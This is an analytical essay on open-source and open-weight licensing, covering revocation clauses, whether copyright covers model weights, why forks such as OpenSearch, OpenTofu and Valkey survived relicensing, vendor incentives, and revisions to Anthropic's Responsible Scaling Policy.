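Permissive licenses are the easy case. Meituan, a Chinese food delivery and e-commerce company, published the weights of its LongCat-2.5 model under the MIT License on November 9, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision*). People who downloaded them can rely on the same arguments against revocation as users of MIT software, and Meituan can release its next model on any terms it likes. It probably has more freedom to do so than Elastic had, because a single company usually trains a model and there are not many outside copyright holders whose consent it might need.

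Such licenses are common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 223 were under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8 percent had custom licenses with an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. Fifteen percent had no explicit license, so their users have no written permission to rely on.

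Custom licenses can give the developer several ways to take something back:

- **Acceptable-use clauses** make the permission depend on what people do with the model. The license for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, for example, forbids people to spread "verifiably false information and/or content with the purpose of harming others".
- **Termination clauses** end the permission under conditions that the developer sets. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) reports that open-source advocates criticized Meta's license for its Llama models because it was explicitly revocable.
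- **Update clauses** let the developer change the rules for a model that people already have, for instance by binding them to the latest version of a policy on its website.

A careful user is fairly safe if the developer may terminate the license only when a user breaks the rules. But if the developer may also rewrite the rules, the same user can be in breach next year for something the license allows today. Elastic never had that power over the Apache build of 7.10.2. A company planning to build a product on a custom-licensed model should read the termination and update clauses before the list of forbidden uses.

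Some developers attach a usage policy to a standard open-source license and hope that both apply. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has also published a usage policy for them, but neither the license nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such restrictions, because it grants broad rights and already lists the conditions for passing the work on. They also cite section 9 to show that users need not accept the license. That section is about warranties, but the rest of their argument holds without it. American courts are also skeptical of terms that a website only links to when users had no real notice of them.

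An irrevocable license may conflict with a developer's legal duties. California's AI Transparency Act requires the companies it covers to revoke a license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed a required disclosure feature, but Apache 2.0 doesn't let them do so.

### Whether copyright covers model weights

All of this assumes that the developer has something to license. Apache 2.0 defines the "Work" it covers as a "work of authorship". A search engine clearly qualifies, since programmers wrote it, but it is much less clear whether model weights have an author. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that in most cases they don't, at least under American law.

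Henderson and Lemley start from the U.S. Copyright Office's position that a human must have exercised "creative control" over a work for copyright to protect it. The Office compares someone who prompts an AI system to a client who gives instructions to an artist, and does not treat that person as the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person selected. They add that American copyright excludes processes and methods of operation, and that weights could be viewed as purely functional.

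The strongest argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although no human wrote those digits one by one. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates object code directly from a program that people did write, whereas weights have no such original. A developer could also argue that weights are a compilation of the training data, but the developer usually doesn't own that data.

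I find no ruling that settles this.

Chae and colleagues also report no settled precedent, though they too think weights are unlikely to qualify. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the application of open-source licenses to weights as actively debated.

If copyright does not cover weights, a restrictive license loses most of its force. In a 2021 comment on LWN, Mitchell observed that people who sue over license violations tend to claim both breach of copyright and breach of contract. Without copyright, only the contract claim would remain, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who got the weights from a friend or an unofficial download site may never have agreed to the license. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright leaves free to copy. When they wrote, no model developer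 had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also says that open-weight licenses often have limited enforceability, and it treats access to the weights as the more pressing concern.

People who hold weights under Apache 2.0 have much less to fear. If the weights aren't protected by copyright, they don't need a copyright license to copy or change them, and the developer has even less to revoke. The patent grant and the copyright license on any code that came with the model could still be useful to them.

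A newer license, OpenMDW, is meant to reduce the confusion by covering weights, code, documentation and data together. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026) counted 48 groups of models released under it by 12 publishers. The license makes clear which parts of a release the publisher is offering, but no license can create a copyright that the law does not recognize.

A developer also cannot grant rights that belong to somebody else. Authors and publishers may claim that a model's weights contain copies of their works, and courts disagree about whether weights can. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court treated memorized works in a model's parameters as reproductions, within days of a London court finding that the weights in its case contained no copies. If a rights holder won such a case against a company using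 Apache-licensed weights, the company could not expect the developer to pay, because section 7 of the license disclaims any warranty of non-infringement.

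## What it takes for a fork to survive

The Apache license allowed Amazon to copy Elasticsearch 7.10.2 and keep developing it, but Amazon still needed developers. When the error-message flaw came to light in July 2021, someone had to write, test and publish a fix. A fork needs people who will keep doing this for years, and most projects that vendors have relicensed were never forked.

### How often a license change produces a lasting fork

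In *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), Dawn Foster of CHAOSS, a project that develops ways to measure the health of open-source communities, counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open-source licenses to more restrictive ones since 2018. She found only five lasting forks, which followed decisions by three vendors. Elastic's change led to OpenSearch and OpenSearch Dashboards (forked from Kibana), HashiCorp's to OpenTofu (from Terraform) and OpenBao (from Vault), and Redis's to Valkey.

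A newer count found a similar rate. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) followed 105 data and AI tools from January 2018 to May 2026 and recorded 16 changes to source-available licenses and four forks. One of the forks, Trino, came from a dispute over how to run the Presto project, not from a license change, which leaves three forks for 16 license changes. That is a little under one in five, compared with a little over one in four in Foster's count if her 18 projects include Kibana and Vault.

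Even these rates are probably too high for software in general. Dmitrenko built his sample partly from popularity rankings, and he acknowledges that it underrepresents projects that ended with little notice. When a little-known program changes its license, its few users are more likely to pick something else than to start a fork, and nobody records the episode.

The famous forks also don't reliably show what a fork needs to survive. Foster chose her three cases because each had produced a fork, so she can show what the survivors have in common but not whether the failures had it too. Suppose every surviving fork had a rich backer. Rich backers might keep forks alive, or they might prefer to back forks of popular programs, which would have found volunteers anyway. To tell which, a researcher would need to study forks that died and license changes that led to no fork, and there are many of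 both. Banon said in 2019 that none of the earlier forks of Elastic's products had lasted, and Dmitrenko's catalog lists no fork after the license changes at CockroachDB, ArangoDB or ScyllaDB.

MongoDB is the most useful of the missing cases. Its 2018 license change began the recent wave of relicensing but did not lead to a fork, as Foster (2026) notes in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. Amazon had the money and engineers to start one from the last AGPLv3 version. But Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, point out that Amazon instead profits from MongoDB's popularity by selling DocumentDB, a hosted, MongoDB-compatible database. The copyleft license may also have put Amazon off.

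### Who wrote the code

Foster studied who works on a project before and after its license changes. She counted commits, which are saved batches of changes, and the lines of code each one added or deleted. She covered only each project's main repository, usually for a year at a time. She identified contributors' employers from their GitHub profiles or work email addresses. If those didn't show an employer, she searched LinkedIn or asked people in the project. She did this only for people with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

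| Project and period | Frequent contributors employed by the controlling company | Their share of added lines | Frequent contributors from outside | Their share of added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before the change | 67 | 96% | 3 | under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 96% | 2 | under 1% |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 | 80% | 2 | 7% |
| OpenSearch, last year under Amazon | 40 | 63% | 6 | 11% |
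| Terraform, year before the change | 21 | 93% | 2 | under 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 90% | 2 | under 1% |
| Redis, year before the change | 6 | 80% | 12 | 12% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 75% | 0 | 0% |

Elasticsearch had almost no outside engineers, so Elastic lost very few when it changed the license, and Amazon had no group of experienced outsiders to recruit. Foster found nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change and later contributed to OpenSearch. Five of them worked for Amazon, including one who had left Elastic for Amazon in November 2020, two months before Elastic announced its new terms. Foster thinks such people gave the fork some continuity, but Amazon still had to build most of its team.

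The fall in Amazon's share from 80 to 63 percent suggests that the project was opening up, but these figures cover only frequent contributors. In OpenSearch's last year under Amazon, about a quarter of the added lines came from people with fewer than ten commits, some of whom may also have worked for Amazon. Its true share could have been anywhere from 80 to 93 percent in the first year and from 63 to 89 percent in the last, so it may hardly have changed. The outside work also depended heavily on one engineer at Aiven, a company that sells hosted OpenSearch, who wrote about three quarters of the lines that frequent outside contributors added in the last year.

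OpenSearch survived even though it grew far more slowly than Elasticsearch, the program it was forked from. Over roughly the same year, ending in late summer 2024, Elastic's frequent contributors added 2.6 million lines to Elasticsearch, while Amazon's added 238,000 to OpenSearch. The real gap is smaller, because Elastic keeps its additional features in its main repository, while OpenSearch spreads its code over more than a hundred repositories, only one of which Foster counted.

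### Terraform's users and Redis's contributors

Terraform is a program for setting up servers and other cloud services from written instructions. HashiCorp moved it from the open-source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License in August 2023. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking the company to reconsider, and when it refused, a group of users launched a fork, OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation. Nobody who worked on OpenTofu had ever contributed to Terraform, and Terraform had hardly any outside contributors to recruit. In the year before the change, the two most active outsiders had added 84 lines to Terraform between them.

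Far fewer people worked on OpenTofu than signed the manifesto. In its first year, 31 people at 11 organizations made at least five commits each. Ten of them worked for Spacelift and wrote 55 percent of the added lines, while employees of Env0 and Scalr wrote another 24 percent. All three companies sell services for running Terraform, and HashiCorp had changed Terraform's license to make competing with HashiCorp harder.

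Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had a much stronger outside community. In the year before Redis changed its license, 12 frequent contributors from other companies made 54 percent of the commits, and six Redis employees made 28 percent. The employees wrote most of the added lines, but according to Foster a few very large changes inflated their share. In 2018, the same year as Elastic's "never", the company also promised that the project would always remain under its permissive BSD license.

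Redis broke that promise on March 20, 2024. Eight days later a group of its outside contributors, with their employers' public support, launched Valkey under the Linux Foundation. Over the next six months, nobody outside Redis made five or more commits to the original project. Valkey had 29 frequent contributors in that time, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. By the end of its first year, according to Foster's 2026 update, it had 52 at 13 companies. Of these, 22 had come from Redis, so Valkey was also attracting new people.

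Line counts can also mislead. In Valkey's first six months, Google's two engineers appear to have written 41 percent of the added lines, but most of those came from two changes to the code's formatting. Amazon had the most people, 13, and made the most commits.

Redis looks like the exception among relicensed projects. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compares the year before and the year after relicensing for Kibana, MongoDB, Terraform and Confluent's data-management tool Schema Registry. It classifies contributors as core, regular or occasional, and separates vendors' employees from outsiders. Activity mostly held steady or fell modestly, and the vendors' own staff made most of the commits both before and after. There was no mass exodus of outside core contributors. Some core contributors did less, while some inactive contributors returned.

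Lumbard and colleagues describe much the same pattern across all four projects, though only Kibana and Terraform had lasting forks. Losing contributors is therefore a poor sign of whether a project has a serious rival. A vendor that writes nearly all its own code can keep every engineer and still lose users. Foster's 2026 update uses GitHub stars, which people use to bookmark projects, as a rough measure of use. It suggests that relicensed projects lost some users to their forks, and that OpenTofu and Valkey drew away more than OpenSearch did. Stars reflect interest better than installations, though, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

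### OpenSearch leaves Amazon

Amazon owned OpenSearch for almost three and a half years before transferring it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, on September 16, 2024. Doubrovkine (2024), an Amazon engineer who worked on the six-page proposal for the transfer, recalls that Adam Selipsky, then the chief executive of AWS, read it, invited tough questions from his executives and approved it. The Apache license never required Amazon to give up control of the project.

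The Linux Foundation (2024) set up the OpenSearch Software Foundation to support the project, with AWS, SAP and Uber as top-tier members and a technical steering committee. Aiven and DigitalOcean, which compete with Amazon in selling hosted OpenSearch, joined at a lower tier. IBM later became a top-tier member for $150,000 a year, according to It's FOSS's *IBM Joins OpenSearch Software Foundation to Advance AI-Powered Search and RAG*. That would pay for about one experienced engineer. Fees on that scale can cover events and administration, but the project still depends on companies assigning their own staff to write code.

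How much of the code Amazon writes now is unclear. A year after the move, OpenSearch reported more than 3,300 contributors and over 400 contributing organizations. Some of the work from outside Amazon was substantial. OpenSearch credited Uber with a new way to feed in data, Intel with faster searches on its processors, and SAP and SAS with support for a government encryption standard. But the total counts someone who fixed one typo the same as a full-time engineer. Using a stricter method, Foster had found 46 frequent contributors to the main repository in the year before the move, 40 of them at Amazon.

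Bianca Lewis, the foundation's executive director, gave similar totals in an August interview for *OpenSearch Is Done Being Called "the Elasticsearch Fork"* (Prakash, 2026), and described OpenSearch and Elasticsearch as completely independent projects that still suit many of the same uses. In September, Freedain, Schnitter and colleagues reported in *Driving open governance* (2026) that the steering committee had modernized its elections and refreshed its membership.

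### Five conditions for survival

Judging by the forks that survived, a fork's survival depends on five conditions: complete code, engineers who know it, a funder with revenue at stake, users who can switch, and governance that others trust. In these cases, some conditions appear to matter much more than others.

All the lasting forks began with the complete source code of a working program, under a license that allowed competition. Amazon had to separate the open part of Elasticsearch from Elastic's own code, but nothing essential was missing. A vendor can make forking harder without changing its license. Perforce, which owns the server-management program Puppet, slowed its publication of new code, and the open version fell several releases behind the one Perforce offers under its own terms. In January 2025 users forked the open version as OpenVox. The program worked, but they had to do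 without Perforce's latest improvements or write their own. Missing pieces are a more serious problem for AI models, because a developer can release the weights and withhold the data and code that produced them.

Experience with the code helps a fork get started, but engineers can acquire it later. Foster notes that insiders led many successful older forks, such as LibreOffice, forked from the office software OpenOffice, and MariaDB, forked from the database MySQL. Insiders also led Valkey. OpenSearch had only a handful of people who had worked on Elasticsearch, and OpenTofu had nobody from Terraform, yet both survived because companies paid engineers while they learned.

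That makes the funder more important than the engineers' experience. The main backers of all three forks sold something that the new license threatened. Amazon had its hosted search service, Spacelift had its Terraform business, and several cloud companies backed Valkey. Public support is a much weaker sign that a fork will survive, as OpenTofu shows, since it had a long manifesto but few contributors. A funder can also lose interest. If Spacelift left OpenTofu, the project would need to replace the people who wrote more than half of its first year's code.

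Users can switch most easily when a fork is new. OpenSearch 1.0 worked with the client libraries for Elasticsearch 7.10.2. Amazon was also already hosting Elasticsearch for customers, so it could offer them an upgrade to OpenSearch without a change of supplier. Valkey, which started from Redis 7.2.4, was just as close to the original at first. But forks drift from the original over time. OpenSearch and Elasticsearch have now developed separately for more than five years, so a company moving between them should expect real migration work.

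Trusted governance seems to help a fork grow, but OpenSearch survived without a neutral owner. Dmitrenko lists it among the forks that had a foundation behind them within months, but Amazon owned it until 2024. Valkey and OpenTofu started under a foundation, and Foster found that more companies shared the work on them. For Valkey, this is partly because companies were already contributing to Redis. The foundation did not have to recruit them, though it may have made it easier for them to cooperate.

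A foundation does offer good protection against another license change. None of the 43 foundation-run projects in Dmitrenko's sample moved to a source-available license, compared with 15 of the other 62. Vendors that expect to charge for their software may avoid foundations, which would explain part of the difference. But in at least one case a foundation clearly stopped a change. In April 2025 the company Synadia tried to take NATS, a messaging system, out of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the branch of the Linux Foundation that OpenTofu joined the same month. It wanted to put the software under the Business Source License. The Linux Foundation controlled the NATS name, and Synadia backed down within weeks.

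The same foundation could not prevent a different kind of withdrawal at Linkerd, which manages traffic between parts of an application. All of Linkerd's maintainers worked for the vendor Buoyant, which announced in February 2024 that only its customers would get the stable, ready-made releases. The source code stayed under Apache 2.0, so Buoyant broke no rule. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a foundation's project should therefore ask who employs its maintainers. That question still matters for OpenSearch as long as Amazon's share of the work is unclear.

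Complete code and a funder with revenue at stake seem nearly essential, since every well-documented survivor had both. But they don't guarantee a fork, because Amazon had access to both in MongoDB's case and sold a different product instead. The evidence for the other three conditions is weaker, and a good study of failed forks could change the ranking.

### What AI coding agents change

Foster's contributor figures end in March 2025. Since then, AI coding agents have greatly reduced the work needed to change a large program. They would probably have shortened the six months Amazon took to get OpenSearch ready for production, since much of the work was well defined and built on an existing program. OpenTofu's engineers, who had to learn an unfamiliar program, could have asked an agent to explain it. A small company could also use an agent to repair its own copy, as the online shop running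 Elasticsearch 7.10.2 might have wanted to do in July 2021.

Maintaining a fork is a different job from rewriting a program, where engineers can compare the new version with the old one. A fork's maintainers have to decide which features to add, whose bug reports to trust and which changes might break a customer's system, and persuade users that they will still be there later. Stannard (2026) argues in *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem* that language models cannot replace experienced people who are motivated to solve their customers' problems. He asks whether somebody who starts a fork today will still be working on it in ten years. He also writes that relicensing a popular project is now "risk-free in a way it was not five years ago", which would be odd if easily made forks had become a serious threat to vendors.

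Vendors can use the same agents, so a fork gains little ground if both sides write code faster. Agents also make it easier for a large company to maintain a private copy for its own use, or to build a compatible replacement without starting from the vendor's code, as Amazon did for MongoDB. Each company that does so is one fewer that might pay engineers to work on a shared fork. More people will probably start forks now that the first few months take so much less work, but I expect a smaller share of those forks to last.

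## When abandoning open terms pays

Before relicensing, a vendor has to work out what it would gain and guess whether anyone will fork the last open version and how strong the fork will be. By 2021 Elastic needed the Apache license less to attract users, and Amazon had built a competing business on the code released under it.

### Why openness becomes less useful to a vendor

In *Let’s celebrate relicensing from an open source to a proprietary license* (2023), Dirk Riehle, a computer science professor who studies open-source vendors, argues that investors pay a young company to find out whether anyone can build its product, whether anybody cares about it, whether it can support a business, and whether the wider economy wants it. An open-source license helps the company find out quickly, because developers can try the program without paying or negotiating. Once the answers are yes, the company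 needs that help less, and Riehle expects many vendors, "if not all", to move to stricter terms.

A permissive license attracts developers, but it also lets competitors use the code. Riehle's *Why Now?* contrasts complete programs, which a business department buys, with components, which developers build into their own software. A vendor of complete programs can put everything under the AGPLv3, which discourages competitors because they would have to publish any code they combined with it. A search engine is a component, and developers avoid components that might force them to publish their own code. Component vendors therefore put permissive terms on at least the parts that customers combine with their own code, and cloud companies can use those parts too.

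Riehle writes in *Free-to-Use, Unless You Are a Cloud Provider (The New Strategy?)* that the vendor's main concern later moves from adoption to converting users into paying customers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz describes the same sequence as a normal change of pricing strategy, in which a startup first spreads its product widely and then tries to earn as much as it can, mostly from large customers.

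Elastic's figures fit this account. In its annual report, Elastic (2021) reported growing from over 2,800 customers in April 2017 to over 15,000 in April 2021. Its own hosted service brought in 17 percent of revenue in the 2019 financial year and 27 percent two years later, so Amazon was competing with a growing part of the business. Elastic also told investors that Amazon's prices might limit how far it could adjust its own prices.

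Riehle thinks people should celebrate relicensing as a sign that a product has succeeded. Investors paid for the risky early work, and without Elasticsearch there would be no OpenSearch. A harsher view, from an article in the database magazine DBTA, is that such companies used open source for marketing and took from the community to build their products. That complaint applies more to Redis, which relied heavily on outside engineers, than to Elastic.

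However, a mature vendor can tighten its terms without leaving open source. The vendor of Grafana, a dashboard program that began as a fork of Kibana, did so by moving it from Apache 2.0 to the AGPLv3.

### Promises that become expensive to keep

A vendor can sincerely promise never to change its license and still have good reason to break the promise three years later. The promise helps the vendor most early on, when developers are choosing a search engine and worry about depending on one company. It hurts the vendor later, when those developers have built their products and competitors are earning money from the code. By then the vendor has its users, and most of them stay even if it breaks the promise. Economists call this commitment problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. An AI developer that promises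 to pause can face the same problem if its rivals keep going.

Users who understand this will discount the promise from the start. In *Stop maligning commercial open source, start helping it*, Riehle writes that he would not rely on a chief executive's promise never to relicense, because chief executives come and go while investors tend to stay. But Shay Banon was Elastic's chief executive both when the company said in April 2018 that it would "never" change the license and when it did so in January 2021. Between those dates, Elastic went public in October 2018 and its hosted service became much more important to its revenue.

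This is why an honest promise can be as unreliable as a dishonest one. A company choosing a search engine in 2018 needed to know what Elastic would want in 2021, however sincere Elastic was then. *The Commercial Open Source Pledge* (Riehle, 2019) offers a model pledge that is more useful for predicting what a vendor will want, in which the vendor declares that it intends to earn as large a return for its shareholders as it can. A vendor would find that declaration easy to keep, but nobody would choose a product because of it, which may help explain why vendors showed little interest in the pledge.

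### A simple rule, with invented numbers

The following rule illustrates the incentive. It is not a model that anyone has fitted to data. A vendor changes its terms when

r × H > A + F

H is the yearly revenue rivals earn by hosting the vendor's software, and r is the share of it the vendor expects to win back. A is the yearly value of the users who would have arrived or stayed only under the open license. F is the cost of reputational damage and disruption, spread over the same years. All the amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

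| | Young firm | Mature firm, no fork | Mature firm, strong fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' hosting revenue (H) | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Share won back (r) | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Gain (r × H) | 0.6 | 30 | 10 |
| Lost adoption (A) | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Reputation and disruption (F) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Net result | −5.4 | +12 | −8 |

The young firm should stay open. Even if it won back every dollar its rivals earned, it would gain $2 million and lose $6 million. The mature firm loses more users and goodwill in absolute terms, but its rivals earn so much that winning back 30 percent of their revenue outweighs the loss.

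A credible fork changes the result because rivals' customers no longer have to choose between the vendor and an aging version of the program. If Amazon offers them OpenSearch, most can stay with Amazon. In the example, r falls from 30 to 10 percent, and the license change loses $8 million a year. The mature firm breaks even when r is 18 percent. A fork that also attracted the vendor's own users would raise A and increase the loss.

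The vendor has to decide before it knows whether there will be a fork. With these numbers, relicensing pays on average unless the vendor thinks a strong fork is more than 60 percent likely. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the license changes that Dmitrenko and Foster counted led to lasting forks. At a one-in-four chance, the mature firm would expect to gain $7 million, so lasting forks are too rare in general to deter a vendor like this one.

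A vendor with a famous product can't safely use that average, because the hosting revenue that makes relicensing attractive also gives rivals a reason to pay for a fork. A rival can lower r without forking, by selling a compatible replacement, as Amazon did for MongoDB.

A public promise raises F, because breaking an explicit "never" loses more goodwill than changing a license without having promised anything. But to stop the mature firm that expects no fork, the promise would have to add more than $12 million a year to the cost of abandoning open terms. It would do so only if many customers would leave over a broken promise.

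The possibility of a fork can restrain vendors even if no one forks their product. Riehle writes in *The new coming relicensing scare?* that it arguably keeps them from overcharging customers who find it hard to leave. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk called the eight days it took to announce Valkey "shocking" for a project of that size. In *What now, open source infrastructure startups?*, Riehle (2024) expected the episode to dampen enthusiasm for companies that have sole control of an open-source product.

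That protection weakens once a vendor has moved to source-available terms, because users can't easily build a competing community around a later version if its license forbids competition. Riehle expects that some maturing vendor will eventually stop offering a free version, and users who won't pay will be left with an old copy. He also thinks this would probably ruin the business model, because nobody would trust the next vendor that tried it.

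### What the financial results show

The best-known test of whether license changes pay is a comparison RedMonk published in August 2024. It covered the only four companies that had relicensed and also published their accounts. RedMonk compared their revenue, market value and net income over time, marking the date of each license change.

| Company | Sold shares to the public | Changed its license | Market value after the change |
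|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2017 | October 2018 | Rose enormously |
| Elastic | October 2018 | January 2021 | Rose moderately |
| HashiCorp | December 2021 | August 2023 | Fell |
| Confluent | June 2021 | December 2018, for parts of its platform | No public figures from before the change |

Revenue rose after the license changes, but at about the same rate as before. None of the four companies was making a profit. RedMonk concluded that there was no clear link between leaving open source and a higher company value. It disclosed that Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB were its clients, though this conclusion does not favor them.

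Foster goes further than the evidence allows in citing this comparison as a sign that relicensing does not bring the financial benefits vendors want. RedMonk itself stressed that every company made other decisions in the same years, that the whole stock market moved, and that nobody can observe how the companies would have done under their old licenses. Growing companies usually slow down, so a vendor whose growth stays at 40 percent when it would otherwise have fallen to 35 has gained a lot, even though a chart of its growth shows no change.

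A worthwhile gain could also be too small to detect. If the mature firm in the example has $600 million in revenue, its $12 million gain is 2 percent of that. The gain would raise its growth from, say, 20 to 22 percent for one year, and a few large contracts or a change in exchange rates could hide it. HashiCorp had only a year of results after its license change, and Confluent had none from before its own. The comparison is evidence against any claim that relicensing transforms a company's finances, but it can't distinguish a modest gain from a modest loss.

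Newer figures don't show whether the license change helped Elastic. Elastic (2026) reported revenue of $1.739 billion for the year to April 2026, up 17 percent, and Elastic (2026) reported growth of 15 percent for the following quarter. Quarterly revenue had been growing by 43 percent shortly before the license change, but Elastic is a much bigger company now, and much else has affected demand for software since 2021. A rise in its hosted service's share of revenue wouldn't prove much either, because before the change that share was already growing by about five percentage points a year.

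The evidence about A, the value of lost adoption, is somewhat better, and it suggests that the loss was small. Elastic warned investors in 2021 that leaving open source might harm adoption. In a 2024 podcast interview about Elastic's return to open source, Banon said that use of the program had kept growing and "didn't change that much", although some contributors had left, along with some companies that had a rule to use only open source. Vendors have told Riehle that source-available licenses attract users just as well as open ones. All of these sources have a stake in the question, but most people who downloaded Elasticsearch before 2021 had already accepted Elastic's own license, so it would be surprising if many had left over the change. Elastic's experience is a weak guide for a younger vendor, because Elastic changed its terms after it had become the standard choice.

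### Why Elastic and Redis came back

If Elastic lost so few users by leaving open source, something else must explain why it added the AGPLv3 in August 2024. Banon's main explanation was that the original problem had gone away. In Elastic's announcement, he wrote that Amazon was fully invested in its fork, that most of the confusion over names had ended, and that AWS had named Elastic a partner of the year. He said Elastic could now "feel safe" returning. He also hoped to work with the Open Source Initiative on more license options for companies like his.

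In the interview he added a commercial reason. Companies building generative AI products were choosing vector databases, which find text or images with similar meanings, and he wanted to be able to call Elasticsearch an open-source one. Elastic was mature in search but was competing for new users in vector databases, so the "open source" label was useful to it again, which is Riehle's account in reverse. Banon gave the same reason in Elastic's press release, saying the license would increase adoption in vector search.

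By returning, Elastic could recover some of the rule's A and F while putting very little hosting revenue at risk. The AGPLv3 allows hosting, but Banon thought that cloud providers had come to respect its terms and that it was "potentially good enough protection". Amazon, the host Elastic had worried about most, already had OpenSearch and little reason to switch back. Elastic also did not open its paid features, as FOSS Force noted at the time in *Hip, Hip, Hooray! Elastic (Almost) Comes Back Home to Open Source*.

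Redis followed on May 1, 2025, adding the AGPLv3 to version 8. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, its chief executive was franker about the harm done by the 2024 license change. Trollope (2025) wrote that the change "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt the company's relations with its community. This goal is odd under the rule, since a strong fork lowers r. It makes more sense if Redis cared less about winning the cloud companies' customers than about making those companies pay for their own engineering.

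Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, rejoined the company in November 2024. He pressed for the AGPLv3 and found that colleagues had been arguing over it since before he arrived. He thought neither the Open Source Initiative nor programmers had accepted the SSPL. He had also written a new vector search feature and badly wanted to release it as open source. The day after the announcement, antirez (2025) wrote that the AGPLv3's main advantage over the SSPL was that people understood it, regardless of what each license permits.

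Riehle (2025), in *Re-relicensing to open source explained*, sees both returns as a standard arrangement for mature vendors, especially after a fork. The vendor offers a paid license for revenue, a source-available license for adoption, and a strong copyleft license for goodwill. He thinks the copyleft license brings only goodwill, since few companies will collaborate on code under such terms. That may be too dismissive, because companies that had dropped Elasticsearch under open-source-only rules could now come back, and Banon named winning back lost contributors as one of his reasons. But Riehle is probably right about collaboration between companies, because a rival vendor has little reason to improve a product that Elastic can also sell under terms no one else can offer.

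### Did the license change work?

In the announcement, Banon wrote that "while it was painful, it worked". In ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source, but can it regain the community’s trust?*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the open-source database company Percona, asked whether Elastic was instead responding to OpenSearch's success, which would show that forking can influence a vendor. The developer Simon Willison was also "not entirely convinced" by Elastic's explanation.

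Part of the disagreement is about what the change was for. Banon said in 2024 that Elastic's dispute was "just around the trademark". By that measure the change seems to have worked, since Amazon dropped the name within months. Banon also said he had expected the fork and that it made the trademark case easy to resolve. But in 2021 Elastic had told investors that Amazon's service could reduce demand for its products, and that it relied on the restrictions in its new licenses to protect its "proprietary interests". Companies tell investors about every risk they can think of, so this doesn't prove that money drove the decision, but it does make it hard to believe that Elastic cared only about the name. Whether the change won customers from Amazon is unknown, because Elastic's published revenue figures don't separate those customers from others.

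The evidence that a company was forced to return to an open license is stronger for Redis than for Elastic. Redis lost its active outside contributors, and its chief executive admitted the damage. It returned after a little over 13 months, by which time Valkey had over 700 contributors, according to The Stack. Elastic waited more than three and a half years. Banon said he had been considering the return for over a year and that some colleagues asked why the company should bother. It would be strange to ask that at a company that was losing customers over its license. The forced-return explanation also fits HashiCorp poorly, because it had not gone back by August 2024, even though OpenTofu was already a working rival to Terraform.

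Both explanations can be partly true, since the fork made a return safer as well as more attractive. Elastic's sales records would help distinguish them. If Elastic was forced back, the records should show it losing more and more business to OpenSearch before August 2024, with customers giving the license as a reason. If Banon is right, such losses should be few and steady. Dated internal proposals would show whether managers were discussing OpenSearch's growth or the market for vector databases when they began considering a return. To judge whether the original change paid off, an outsider would also need to know how many of Amazon's hosting customers moved to Elastic after 2021, compared with the years before.

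Zaitsev wondered whether Elastic would stick to open source this time, which the AGPLv3 does not oblige it to do. If OpenSearch weakened and Elastic then dropped the open-source option, that would be good evidence that the fork had kept Elastic from dropping it sooner.

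## How published AI safety commitments have been revised

Elastic dropped its promise about licenses in less than three years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its best-known safety promise after about two and a half years. It had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The promise came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework published by an AI company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, so changes to Anthropic's policy can influence many others.

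### From version 1 to version 3.4

In version 1, from September 2023, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards it had to have ready before it trained or released models with certain dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the system "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if training outpaced the safeguards. Anthropic made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

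Version 2, from October 2024, kept the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. But a footnote widened the exception, which Version 1 had limited to emergencies. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act.

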